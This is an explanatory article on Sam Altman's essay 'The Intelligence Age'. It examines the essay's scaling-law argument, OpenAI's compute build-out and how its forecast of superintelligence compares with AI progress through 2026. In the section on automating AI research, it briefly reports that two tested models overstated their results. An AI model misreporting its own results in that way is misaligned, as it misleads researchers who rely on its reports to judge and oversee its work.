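# Sam Altman's essay "The Intelligence Age" and its forecast of superintelligence in "a few thousand days"

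## What the essay says and how its argument runs

*The Intelligence Age* is a short essay that Sam Altman, chief executive of the American AI company OpenAI, published on his personal website on 23 September 2024. In a little over a thousand words, he attributes AI's recent progress to one method, deep learning, which he expects to keep improving as people put more computing power behind it. He writes that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best human minds, may be "a few thousand days" away, and that great prosperity will follow. The number of days made headlines, and Fortune built its report the next morning around it, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (Morris, 2024). OpenAI later reused the title for its own post, *Introducing the Intelligence Age*, which explained why it had run its first television advertisement during the Super Bowl.

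Altman was 39 at the time. He had left Stanford University in his second year, co-founded a location-sharing app, Loopt, and sold it in 2012 for $43.4 million. From 2014 to 2019 he ran Y Combinator, which funds and coaches start-ups. He, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Its aim was to make human-level AI benefit everyone, according to 商傳媒's *OpenAI執行長奧特曼* (2026), a career profile from Taiwan. The board dismissed him in November 2023 and took him back within a week, after more than 700 employees signed a petition.

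In September 2024 a nonprofit still governed OpenAI, but investors could earn a limited return, which the company called its "capped-profit model" in *Our vision for the future of AGI*. (In October 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.) Its best-known product, the chatbot ChatGPT, had more than 200 million weekly users by the end of August 2024, twice as many as the previous November, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says ChatGPT's weekly users have grown to 200 million* (2024).

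Eleven days before the essay appeared, OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (2024) announced the first of the company's reasoning models. Such models work through intermediate steps before giving a final answer, and OpenAI had trained this one to try different strategies and correct its own mistakes. The company reported that it scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model. According to *o1-preview*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's database, the model ranked second of 71 at its release and has since dropped to 151st of 247.

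Altman does not explain why he published the essay when he did. In *An AI Call to Arms*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler considered the o1 launch and a funding round then under way as possible reasons, but settled on the United Nations General Assembly, whose general debate opened the day after the essay appeared.

### The terms

Deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. A neural network consists of simple calculating units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. To train a language model, developers run text through the network, have it predict what comes next, and measure how far off the prediction was. This measure is called the loss. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process a vast number of times. The network picks up regularities such as grammar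 from the data, without anyone writing the rules into it.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Supplying it requires chips, data centres and electricity. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) also count the software that manages the machines.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts how loss falls as model size, data and compute grow. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), the loss of language models follows a power law in all three. For compute alone, the simplest version is L = a·C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are positive fitted constants. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−b), whatever the starting point. Altman presumably means something like this when he writes that deep learning got "predictably better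 with scale", though he names no formula.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company has since relied less on the term, as heise online reported in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

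Superintelligence lies further up the same scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 1997 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote him in their entry on the term for the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. Altman does not define the word in the 2024 essay, but in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever used it for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI".

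Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. Developers, users and society as a whole may intend different things, so whose intentions should count is a separate question. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Neither term appears in the essay, although the 2023 post mentioned existential risk. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Altman describes this idea in one sentence without naming it.

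### The essay in its own order

Altman begins by predicting that within a couple of decades, people will do things that would have looked like magic to their grandparents. He regards this as an old pattern that is about to speed up. He thinks people are more capable than their ancestors because of society rather than genetic change. Society, he writes, is "way smarter and more capable than any one of us" and is in an important sense a form of advanced intelligence itself. He describes human progress as scaffolding that each generation extends, and he expects AI to help people add struts they could not have worked out on their own.

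As examples, Altman predicts that each person will eventually have a team of virtual experts in different fields, and that children will have tutors for any subject, in any language, at whatever pace they need. He also mentions healthcare and made-to-order software. He then turns to prosperity, claiming that everyone's life in the future can be better than anyone's life is now. He grants that there are plenty of miserable rich people, but holds that more wealth would still improve lives around the world.

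Altman next offers what he calls a narrow way to look at history. After thousands of years of accumulated discovery, people have learned to melt sand, add some impurities, arrange it at a tiny scale into computer chips and run energy through it to produce systems that can create increasingly capable AI. He thinks this may turn out to be the most consequential fact of history so far. He then writes that it is "possible" we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days, and puts an exclamation mark in brackets after the number. He says it may take longer, but he is confident we will get there.

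Altman then turns to causes. He gives his answer in three words, "deep learning worked", then expands it to fifteen by adding that it improved predictably with scale and that people put growing resources into it. He writes that humanity found an algorithm that can learn any distribution of data, or really the rules that produce the distribution. A distribution is the pattern of what occurs and how often, such as which words tend to follow which in English. A program that had found the rules could handle new sentences, unlike one that had only memorised old ones. Altman says that with more compute and data, the algorithm gets better, with shocking precision, at helping people solve hard problems. He admits that many details remain open, but he calls it a mistake to get distracted by any particular one and expects people to solve what remains.

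"The Intelligence Age" then predicts that AI models will soon act as personal assistants and handle jobs such as coordinating someone's medical care. Later models, it predicts, will be good enough to help make the next generation of AI and to advance science in every field.

Altman then places the Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and says that reaching it requires compute, energy and human will. Compute has to become cheap and abundant, which takes a lot of energy and chips. He warns that if people build too little infrastructure, AI will be a scarce resource that leads to wars and mostly serves the rich. Siegler considers this passage the real substance of the essay and reads it as a request for governments to help with electricity and other things that OpenAI cannot simply buy.

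The rest of the essay is about benefits and costs. Altman concedes that the story will not be entirely positive and that the stakes are extremely high, but he argues that the upside is so large that people owe it to themselves and to the future to work out how to handle the risks. He expects massive prosperity to define the age. He also predicts that fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics will eventually become commonplace, though progress will be incremental.

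Altman gives the labour market as an example of a downside, saying that AI may change it significantly in the coming years, for better and worse. But he says most jobs will change more slowly than most people think, and he does not fear that people will run out of things to do, even if some of those things would not look like "real jobs" today. He says people want to create and to be useful to one another, and AI will amplify what they can do.

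Altman ends with the example of the lamplighter, who once lit the street lamps. He says nobody now wishes for that job. A lamplighter who saw the present would find its prosperity unimaginable, and Altman expects the world a hundred years from now to look just as unimaginable to people today.

### The argument in steps

Altman writes in short declarative paragraphs and leaves the reader to make most of the connections between them. His argument, in logical order, is roughly as follows.

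1. People grow more capable because each generation adds to the knowledge, tools and institutions that the next one inherits. Altman argues for this, briefly, by ruling out genetic change.
2. AI can add to that inheritance in ways people could not manage alone. He illustrates this with tutors and virtual experts, which are themselves predictions.
3. Deep learning can learn the rules behind any kind of data. He asserts this.
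4. With more compute and data, deep learning gets predictably better at helping people solve hard problems. He asserts this too, as something already observed.
5. People will keep putting more resources into it. He states that they have done so up to now; the argument needs the future tense as well.
6. No remaining technical problem will stop the improvement. He asserts this.
7. Therefore AI will go on improving until it reaches superintelligence, possibly within a few thousand days. This conclusion rests on 3 to 6, but Altman does not derive the number of days from them.
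8. AI will become good enough to help build better AI and to advance every science. He asserts this.
9. Therefore, given abundant energy as well, massive prosperity will follow. This draws on 2, 7 and 8.
10. People will share widely in the benefits only if compute is cheap and plentiful. Here he does give a reason, namely that a scarce resource invites conflict and goes to those who can pay.
11. People can manage the harms, and the benefits justify the effort. For jobs he argues from human nature and from the lamplighter. For other harms he offers no argument.
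12. Therefore people should go ahead "wisely but with conviction", build the infrastructure, and start now on reducing the harms.

Much of the argument depends on the fourth step, but Altman cites no experiment, chart or paper to support it. The step also goes beyond scaling laws of the kind described above, which concern loss, or error in predicting text, while Altman's sentence concerns help with hard problems. He assumes that lower loss brings more help with hard problems but does not argue for it.

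Getting a date for superintelligence from a trend requires a rule for how AI's ability depends on compute, an estimate of how much compute will be available over time, and a level of ability that counts as superintelligence. The date is when the predicted ability reaches that level. Altman says only that AI improves predictably and that resources will increase, and he does not set the level. Readers therefore cannot recalculate the "few thousand days" or say exactly what would have to exist at the end of them.

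The essay gives even less detail on policy. Altman names cheap compute as the only condition for spreading the benefits of AI, and he asks for more chips and energy. He proposes no tax, ownership rule, regulation or safety standard, and he calls for an early start on minimising harms without naming any specific measure.

Three claims in "The Intelligence Age" can each be tested against critics' responses and later events. The first is that deep learning improves with scale, so it should get far more compute and energy. The second is that superintelligence may arrive within a few thousand days. The third is that the result will be shared prosperity, with downsides people can manage.

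## The claim that deep learning improves with scale, and the call for more compute and energy

Altman presumably had in mind the scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Such a law appears as a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes (Weng, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*). A company could therefore train small models cheaply, extend the line, and estimate the loss of a much more expensive one before building it. Most of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, and several, including Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, later co-founded Anthropic, the rival company that makes the chatbot Claude.

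Kaplan's group also suggested that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times bigger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers accordingly built bigger and bigger models and kept training them on about 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

This turned out to be poor advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They traced the disagreement partly to the earlier group's use of one fixed training schedule for every run, which made short runs look less effective than they could have been.

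### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, which still couldn't always guess the next word. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training text. The researchers estimated the constants from their experiments as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

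Take a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of text:

- The size term is 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.083.
- The data term is 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.163.
- The loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

Increasing both N and D tenfold shrinks the two terms to about 0.038 and 0.086, for a loss of about 1.81. This halves the avoidable part of the loss but takes a hundred times as much compute, since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. The geometric average probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%. Another hundredfold increase in compute would lower the loss only to about 1.75.

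The constants are less certain than their decimal places imply. Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated them in 2024 and put the floor E at about 1.82, which would give the two models losses of roughly 1.97 and 1.89. The new estimates do support increasing model size and training text equally, as *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) notes. But equal growth is best only when the goal is the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company with millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it is cheaper to run.

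Hoffmann and colleagues built the 70-billion-weight model in the example, named it Chinchilla, and compared it with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size that had used about the same compute. Chinchilla predicted text better in every category they tested. It also scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60%. These results are decent evidence for Altman's unstated assumption that lower loss brings more useful ability. But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. No one could have predicted those four from the formula, and it does not give a level of loss at which a system becomes superintelligent.

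Altman restated the claim in a February 2025 blog post, *Three Observations*, writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If so, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. This follows from the scaling laws only if intelligence is defined to make it true, for example as the negative logarithm of the avoidable loss, and Altman offers no definition. He justifies the growing expense with a separate observation in the same post, that the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

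The historian Hallam Stevens raised a more basic objection to the essay, arguing that deep learning has worked only for some kinds of problem. The scaling experiments can't answer him because they all concern text prediction, where the right answer is always in the text. Later progress is a better test. Models that once struggled with formal logic now produce proofs of major theorems, so the range of suitable problems is much wider than it looked in 2024. But in mathematics and programming, as in text prediction, a computer can often check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found faster progress on several measures after reasoning models arrived, but a steady pace on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch AI suspects that recent training did not focus on such settings. Stevens seems to be right that progress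 depends on the kind of problem, though models kept improving even on WeirdML V2.

### The slowdown that was partly real

The scaling claim drew public doubts within two months of the essay. The Information reported in November 2024 that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, had plateaued. Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall".

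Outsiders had little data on this until 22 November 2026, when Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. Pachocki argues that AI developers are mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, which is close to Altman's claim. He wanted developers to adopt loss as a common measure for safety limits.

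METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to this record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) puts the fall in loss at about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

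The reports of a slowdown at OpenAI had a real basis, but people who took it for a permanent limit were wrong. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the record as support for his earlier view. That reading seems fair for 2026 but too favorable to his view for the two years before it.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected for this. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, but he notes that OpenAI admitted the sample was small.

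The models kept getting more capable while the loss barely changed. Between April and December 2025, the best OpenAI score in Epoch AI's *eci frontier trend*, which combines many tests into one scale, rose from 147 for o3 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Much of the gain in this period came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. Kaplan's reply to Pachocki on Anthropic's behalf, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), shows this effect clearly in a comparison of OpenAI's models. The scores below are from Anthropic's internal version of the same index, as given in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

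| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt at a much larger model of the older kind. It beat GPT-4o by ten points, so the extra scale probably did buy something. But o3 beat GPT-4o by 22 points with almost no change in loss. (These losses are lower than those in the worked example because they come from code and a different set of tokens, and the two sets of numbers can't be compared.)

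In 2026 the mismatch was reversed, as loss began to fall seven times faster but two indexes of capability showed no such break in their trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR researchers offered a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Whether or not that is correct, people could not tell from the loss what the models would be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

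### Scale or better methods

Under a power law, each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before, so the scaling laws don't predict a sudden sevenfold acceleration. OpenAI either increased its training compute enormously in early 2026, found better ways to use the compute it had, or did both. Its chart can't show which because it plots loss against dates. Raschka says he would love to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, and that plot is needed to support Altman's claim.

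The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had unused computing capacity to exploit. If so, the steep line mostly reflects catching up, and the pace should slow. Greg Brockman's description of a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition fits this explanation well. gw doesn't claim it is definitely true, only that other explanations should first be shown to be better.

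Evidence from Anthropic points more clearly to methods. McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with less than 10^26 calculations each, or at most about 170 times Chinchilla's total. He attributed much of the recent gain to better algorithms but said that compute remains an essential foundation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's very largest models may well have used more than 10^26.

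Better data also improves models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and text collections from each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. But their largest runs used 10^19 calculations, millions of times fewer than a leading model, and the relative gains from data and recipes could be quite different at full size.

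Gundlach reports in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that new algorithms save a larger share of compute at larger scales. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one technique saves 10% on a small run and makes a very large run four times as efficient. A developer with little compute might try such a technique and discard it. Some of the credit for better methods therefore belongs to scale, and the contributions of methods and scale can't be cleanly separated.

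Altman's broad claim has held up, since deep learning kept improving as people put more resources into it. His claim that it improved "predictably" is harder to defend. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed for nearly three years while the company's total computing capacity grew about ninefold. The loss then fell faster than any published formula implied. Much of that capacity served customers or went into reinforcement learning, so this doesn't refute the scaling laws. But a reader who took the essay's claim literally in 2024 would have been surprised by both the plateau and the drop.

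### The case for building

Altman also argues for more compute by warning that scarce AI would lead to wars and become "mostly a tool for rich people". The day after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had already pitched the White House on data centres that would each need 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The timing is consistent with Siegler's reading of the essay as a request to governments.

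In January 2025 OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. By September OpenAI had described the target as 10 gigawatts and named sites for nearly seven.

Altman published *Abundant Intelligence* on 23 September 2025, exactly a year after "The Intelligence Age". He wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. He also made the scarcity argument more specific. He wrote that 10 gigawatts of compute might be enough to cure cancer or to tutor every student on Earth, and that a world short of compute would have to choose between them. He offered no calculation for either claim. That autumn he put OpenAI's commitments at about 30 gigawatts and $1.4 trillion over eight years.

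OpenAI's actual computing capacity was much smaller. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported in January 2026 that it had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Altman's factory, at a gigawatt a week, would add that much in about two weeks. A commenter on the LessWrong post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected the main Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, to reach 1 gigawatt during 2026. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. This covers a shorter period than the $1.4 trillion, but it still seems a more modest plan.

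### Whether more supply has widened access

AI did become far cheaper. Altman claimed in "Three Observations" that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. As an example, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he said that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI's price list shows only a sixfold fall, from $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 at its launch to $5 for GPT-4o. Altman's figure is closer to the 200-fold fall from GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that cost 15 cents.

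ChatGPT's weekly users also grew, from about 300 million in December 2024, according to Outlook Business' *AI Usage Cost Falls 10x Every 12 Months*, to 800 million in October 2025, according to Altman. The later figure was about four times the number just before the essay appeared. Serving that many people requires a great many chips, so more supply was necessary.

It was one cause, though perhaps not the main one. Smaller models and better methods reduced the compute needed for each answer. Competition also lowered the price. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens for its V3 model, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1-preview. The two were not equivalent, since only o1-preview was a reasoning model, but many customers could manage with the cheaper one.

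The worry that AI will favour rich people remains, but it now applies to heavy use rather than basic access. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration*, in November 2026, that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. One day's use would pay for ten years of the $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription. Altman's rule helps explain this gap, because if intelligence depends on the resources used to run a model as well as to train it, anyone who can pay for more computing gets better answers from the same system. Cheap basic access can spread while access to the best results becomes more unequal. More data centres would not necessarily close the gap, since the heaviest users can take up new capacity as fast as companies build it.

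His warning about wars has a similar weakness. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, two years before the essay, to keep a rival from gaining military and technological strength. It would have had the same motive if chips had been plentiful. Abundance might ease a conflict over a scarce good, but here each government also wants to have more than the other.

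## The forecast of superintelligence in "a few thousand days", and the charge of hype

Counted from 23 September 2024, 2,000 days end on 16 March 2030, 3,000 on 10 December 2032 and 5,000 on 2 June 2038. Morris used a range of 2,000 to 5,000 days. Siegler thought the phrase meant at least 3,000 days and could cover anything short of 10,000, which extends the window to February 2052. By 6 December 2026, 804 days had passed, so the forecast was still open on all these readings.

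The forecast is also very hard to prove wrong. Altman wrote that superintelligence in that time was "possible", that "it may take longer", and that he was confident of getting there. If nobody has built it by June 2038, that would still be consistent with what he wrote. He set no deadline for the eventual outcome, so its arrival in almost any year would look like a success, and only a demonstration that superintelligence can never exist would refute him.

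Forecasters avoid this problem by giving a probability and a deadline. Their forecasts can then be graded with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens in time and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If superintelligence did not arrive within 3,000 days, a forecaster who had given it a 10% chance would score 0.01, and one who had given it a 90% chance would score 0.81. Altman's word "possible" is consistent with both probabilities, so his sentence can't be scored this way.

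### How the forecast changed

Altman has returned to the subject many times, including in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post, and in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), written for the company's anniversary. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (2026) reports what he told the German newspaper Die Welt, and Angelo's *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI* (2026) covers his speech at a summit in New Delhi. Two later podcast remarks appear in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (2026). The last two columns below convert his words into dates where possible.

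| When | What Altman or OpenAI said | Source | Date implied | Days after the essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | "conceivable" that AI exceeds expert skill in most domains within ten years | OpenAI | May 2033 | about 3,160 |
| September 2024 | "possible" in "a few thousand days" | Morris | March 2030 to June 2038 | 2,000 to 5,000 |
| June 2025 | "close to building digital superintelligence" | Altman | none | none |
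| September 2025 | "very surprised" if no model can do things people cannot by 2030 | Quiroz-Gutierrez | 2030 | about 1,900 to 2,300 |
| December 2025 | "almost certain" in ten more years | OpenAI | December 2035 | about 4,100 |
| February 2026 | "early versions" may be "only a couple of years away" | Angelo | about February 2028 | about 1,240 |
| July 2026 | "We're now, like, in the singularity" | ABC News | already here | 670 |
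| December 2026 | "on the eve of the singularity" | Stanciuc | soon | none |

The forecast date for superintelligence itself has hardly changed. Counting 3,000 days from the essay gives a date only five months before the end of the ten-year period in OpenAI's May 2023 forecast, though TechSpot thought the essay sounded more optimistic. Altman's confidence has changed much more, from "conceivable" to "possible" to "almost certain".

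The nearer dates are mostly for easier targets. In Die Welt, Altman said that within another couple of years AI might plausibly make discoveries that people could not make alone, and that this would "start to feel like" superintelligence. In New Delhi he spoke of early versions. He said there that superintelligence would run a major company better than any executive "at some point on its development curve", so the early versions might not be able to. Overall, the definition changed more than the date. The New Delhi speech is the best evidence that the date also changed, since he said "true superintelligence" and thought the current trajectory led to it.

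The singularity is a separate idea, which Stanciuc describes as the point where AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it, and ABC News as a threshold at which AI can improve itself. Altman said in July that the world was already in it, but in December that it was still just ahead. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, points out that nobody has agreed on a measurable threshold. Altman told the December podcast's hosts that he couldn't make a confident prediction even about 2029. By then he also wanted limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

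### Three definitions applied to the AI of 2026

The easiest definition of superintelligence to meet is the one Altman gave Die Welt, AI that makes scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own". In mathematics, AI has arguably met it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. It ran to 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, compiled all the files and then ran a second, independently written checker on them. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports no errors from either step.

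Alpöge supplied the first ideas and steered the work, but by his own account Claude far outpaced him near the end, which fits Altman's wording fairly well. But people working without AI released another proof of the generalized hypothesis the same day, and it is under review, according to news reports in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). If it is correct, people could make this discovery without AI, although it took them 167 years.

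Besides the Riemann hypothesis, AI seems to have solved another Millennium Prize problem in September, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other open problems, as Benjamin Todd recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Mathematicians without AI would surely not have solved all these problems in a year. But nobody can settle whether they could ever have solved them, and that determines whether AI meets the "cannot" in Altman's definition.

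The record outside mathematics is thinner. Sanders mentions rentosertib, a drug for lung disease that Insilico Medicine created with generative AI. In September the company said it had dosed the first patient in a trial planned for 320 people. That is progress, but chemists might have found such a drug without AI. In December Altman called current models "obviously capable of net new discovery" but said the next generation would invent things that had been impossible before. On that account, the models that fully meet his Die Welt definition are still to come.

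His New Delhi definition is stricter. It requires a system that would outperform any executive at running a major company and do better research than the best scientists. The evidence about executives is only indirect. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Running a large company is a different job, but it would be odd if a model that fell short as an employee were already better than every chief executive.

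There are better figures for scientists, at least for AI research, the field that matters most for recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged the results. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

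A follow-up post from OpenAI in November showed how uneven the intern's performance was. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026) stressed this contrast in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Doubling in seven months is fast, but the rate is hard to interpret because it covers tasks that researchers chose to hand over. They may avoid tasks they expect the agents to fail, which would inflate the rate, and they may hand over harder ones as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

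Completing a task that someone else has defined is also very different from having a good idea. Owen and Bye (2026) tested the second ability in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent training method invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and asked models that had never seen it to come up with something as good. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence that they can invent one.

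This was a single test built around one method. It was also hard, because the researchers who developed the method had chosen their own problem, and many human researchers would presumably fail if assigned it. Still, a system that did better research than the best scientists should pass easily. Progress may have been faster in mathematics because a proof checker shows immediately whether an argument works, while machine learning experiments are slow and their results are often ambiguous. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. For now the New Delhi definition is clearly unmet, though the gap in AI research is closing quickly.

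The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sets the strictest of the three standards, that AI should match the best human experts in every field. AI fails it if it is weak in even one field, so the mathematical proofs don't help much, and Hong's results and the inference code are enough to show that AI doesn't meet it today. OpenAI's 2023 post required only "most domains", so a system could meet OpenAI's standard years before it met Patel's. Anyone who wants to grade Altman's forecast in 2030 or 2038 would do better to choose a definition now, because by then they will be tempted to choose the one that gives the answer they prefer.

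### Current forecasts and the record of past ones

Some forecasts are earlier than Altman's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to beat people "in almost everything" by 2027, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. But Sanders reports that many researchers doubt a fast takeoff is close, because of limits on computing power and energy and the complexity of the real world. Even Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, one of the most enthusiastic investors in AI, estimated in 2024 that superintelligence was 20 years away.

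The sceptics' reasons are sensible, but their side has the worse recent forecasting record. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, were furthest off. AI experts were closer but also underestimated it. The main exception was company leaders, who were only slightly too optimistic.

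Todd included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His prediction was higher than most, but models reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected models to handle three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and models did so in April. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast when it came out, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70–90% as quickly as it described.

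The experts' biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, three months after Altman's essay, more than 1,000 published AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind. Their median answer was about 2054, which was about 28 years too late. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Readers who dismissed the "few thousand days" in 2024 because experts expected slower progress were relying on a group that was wrong on this question.

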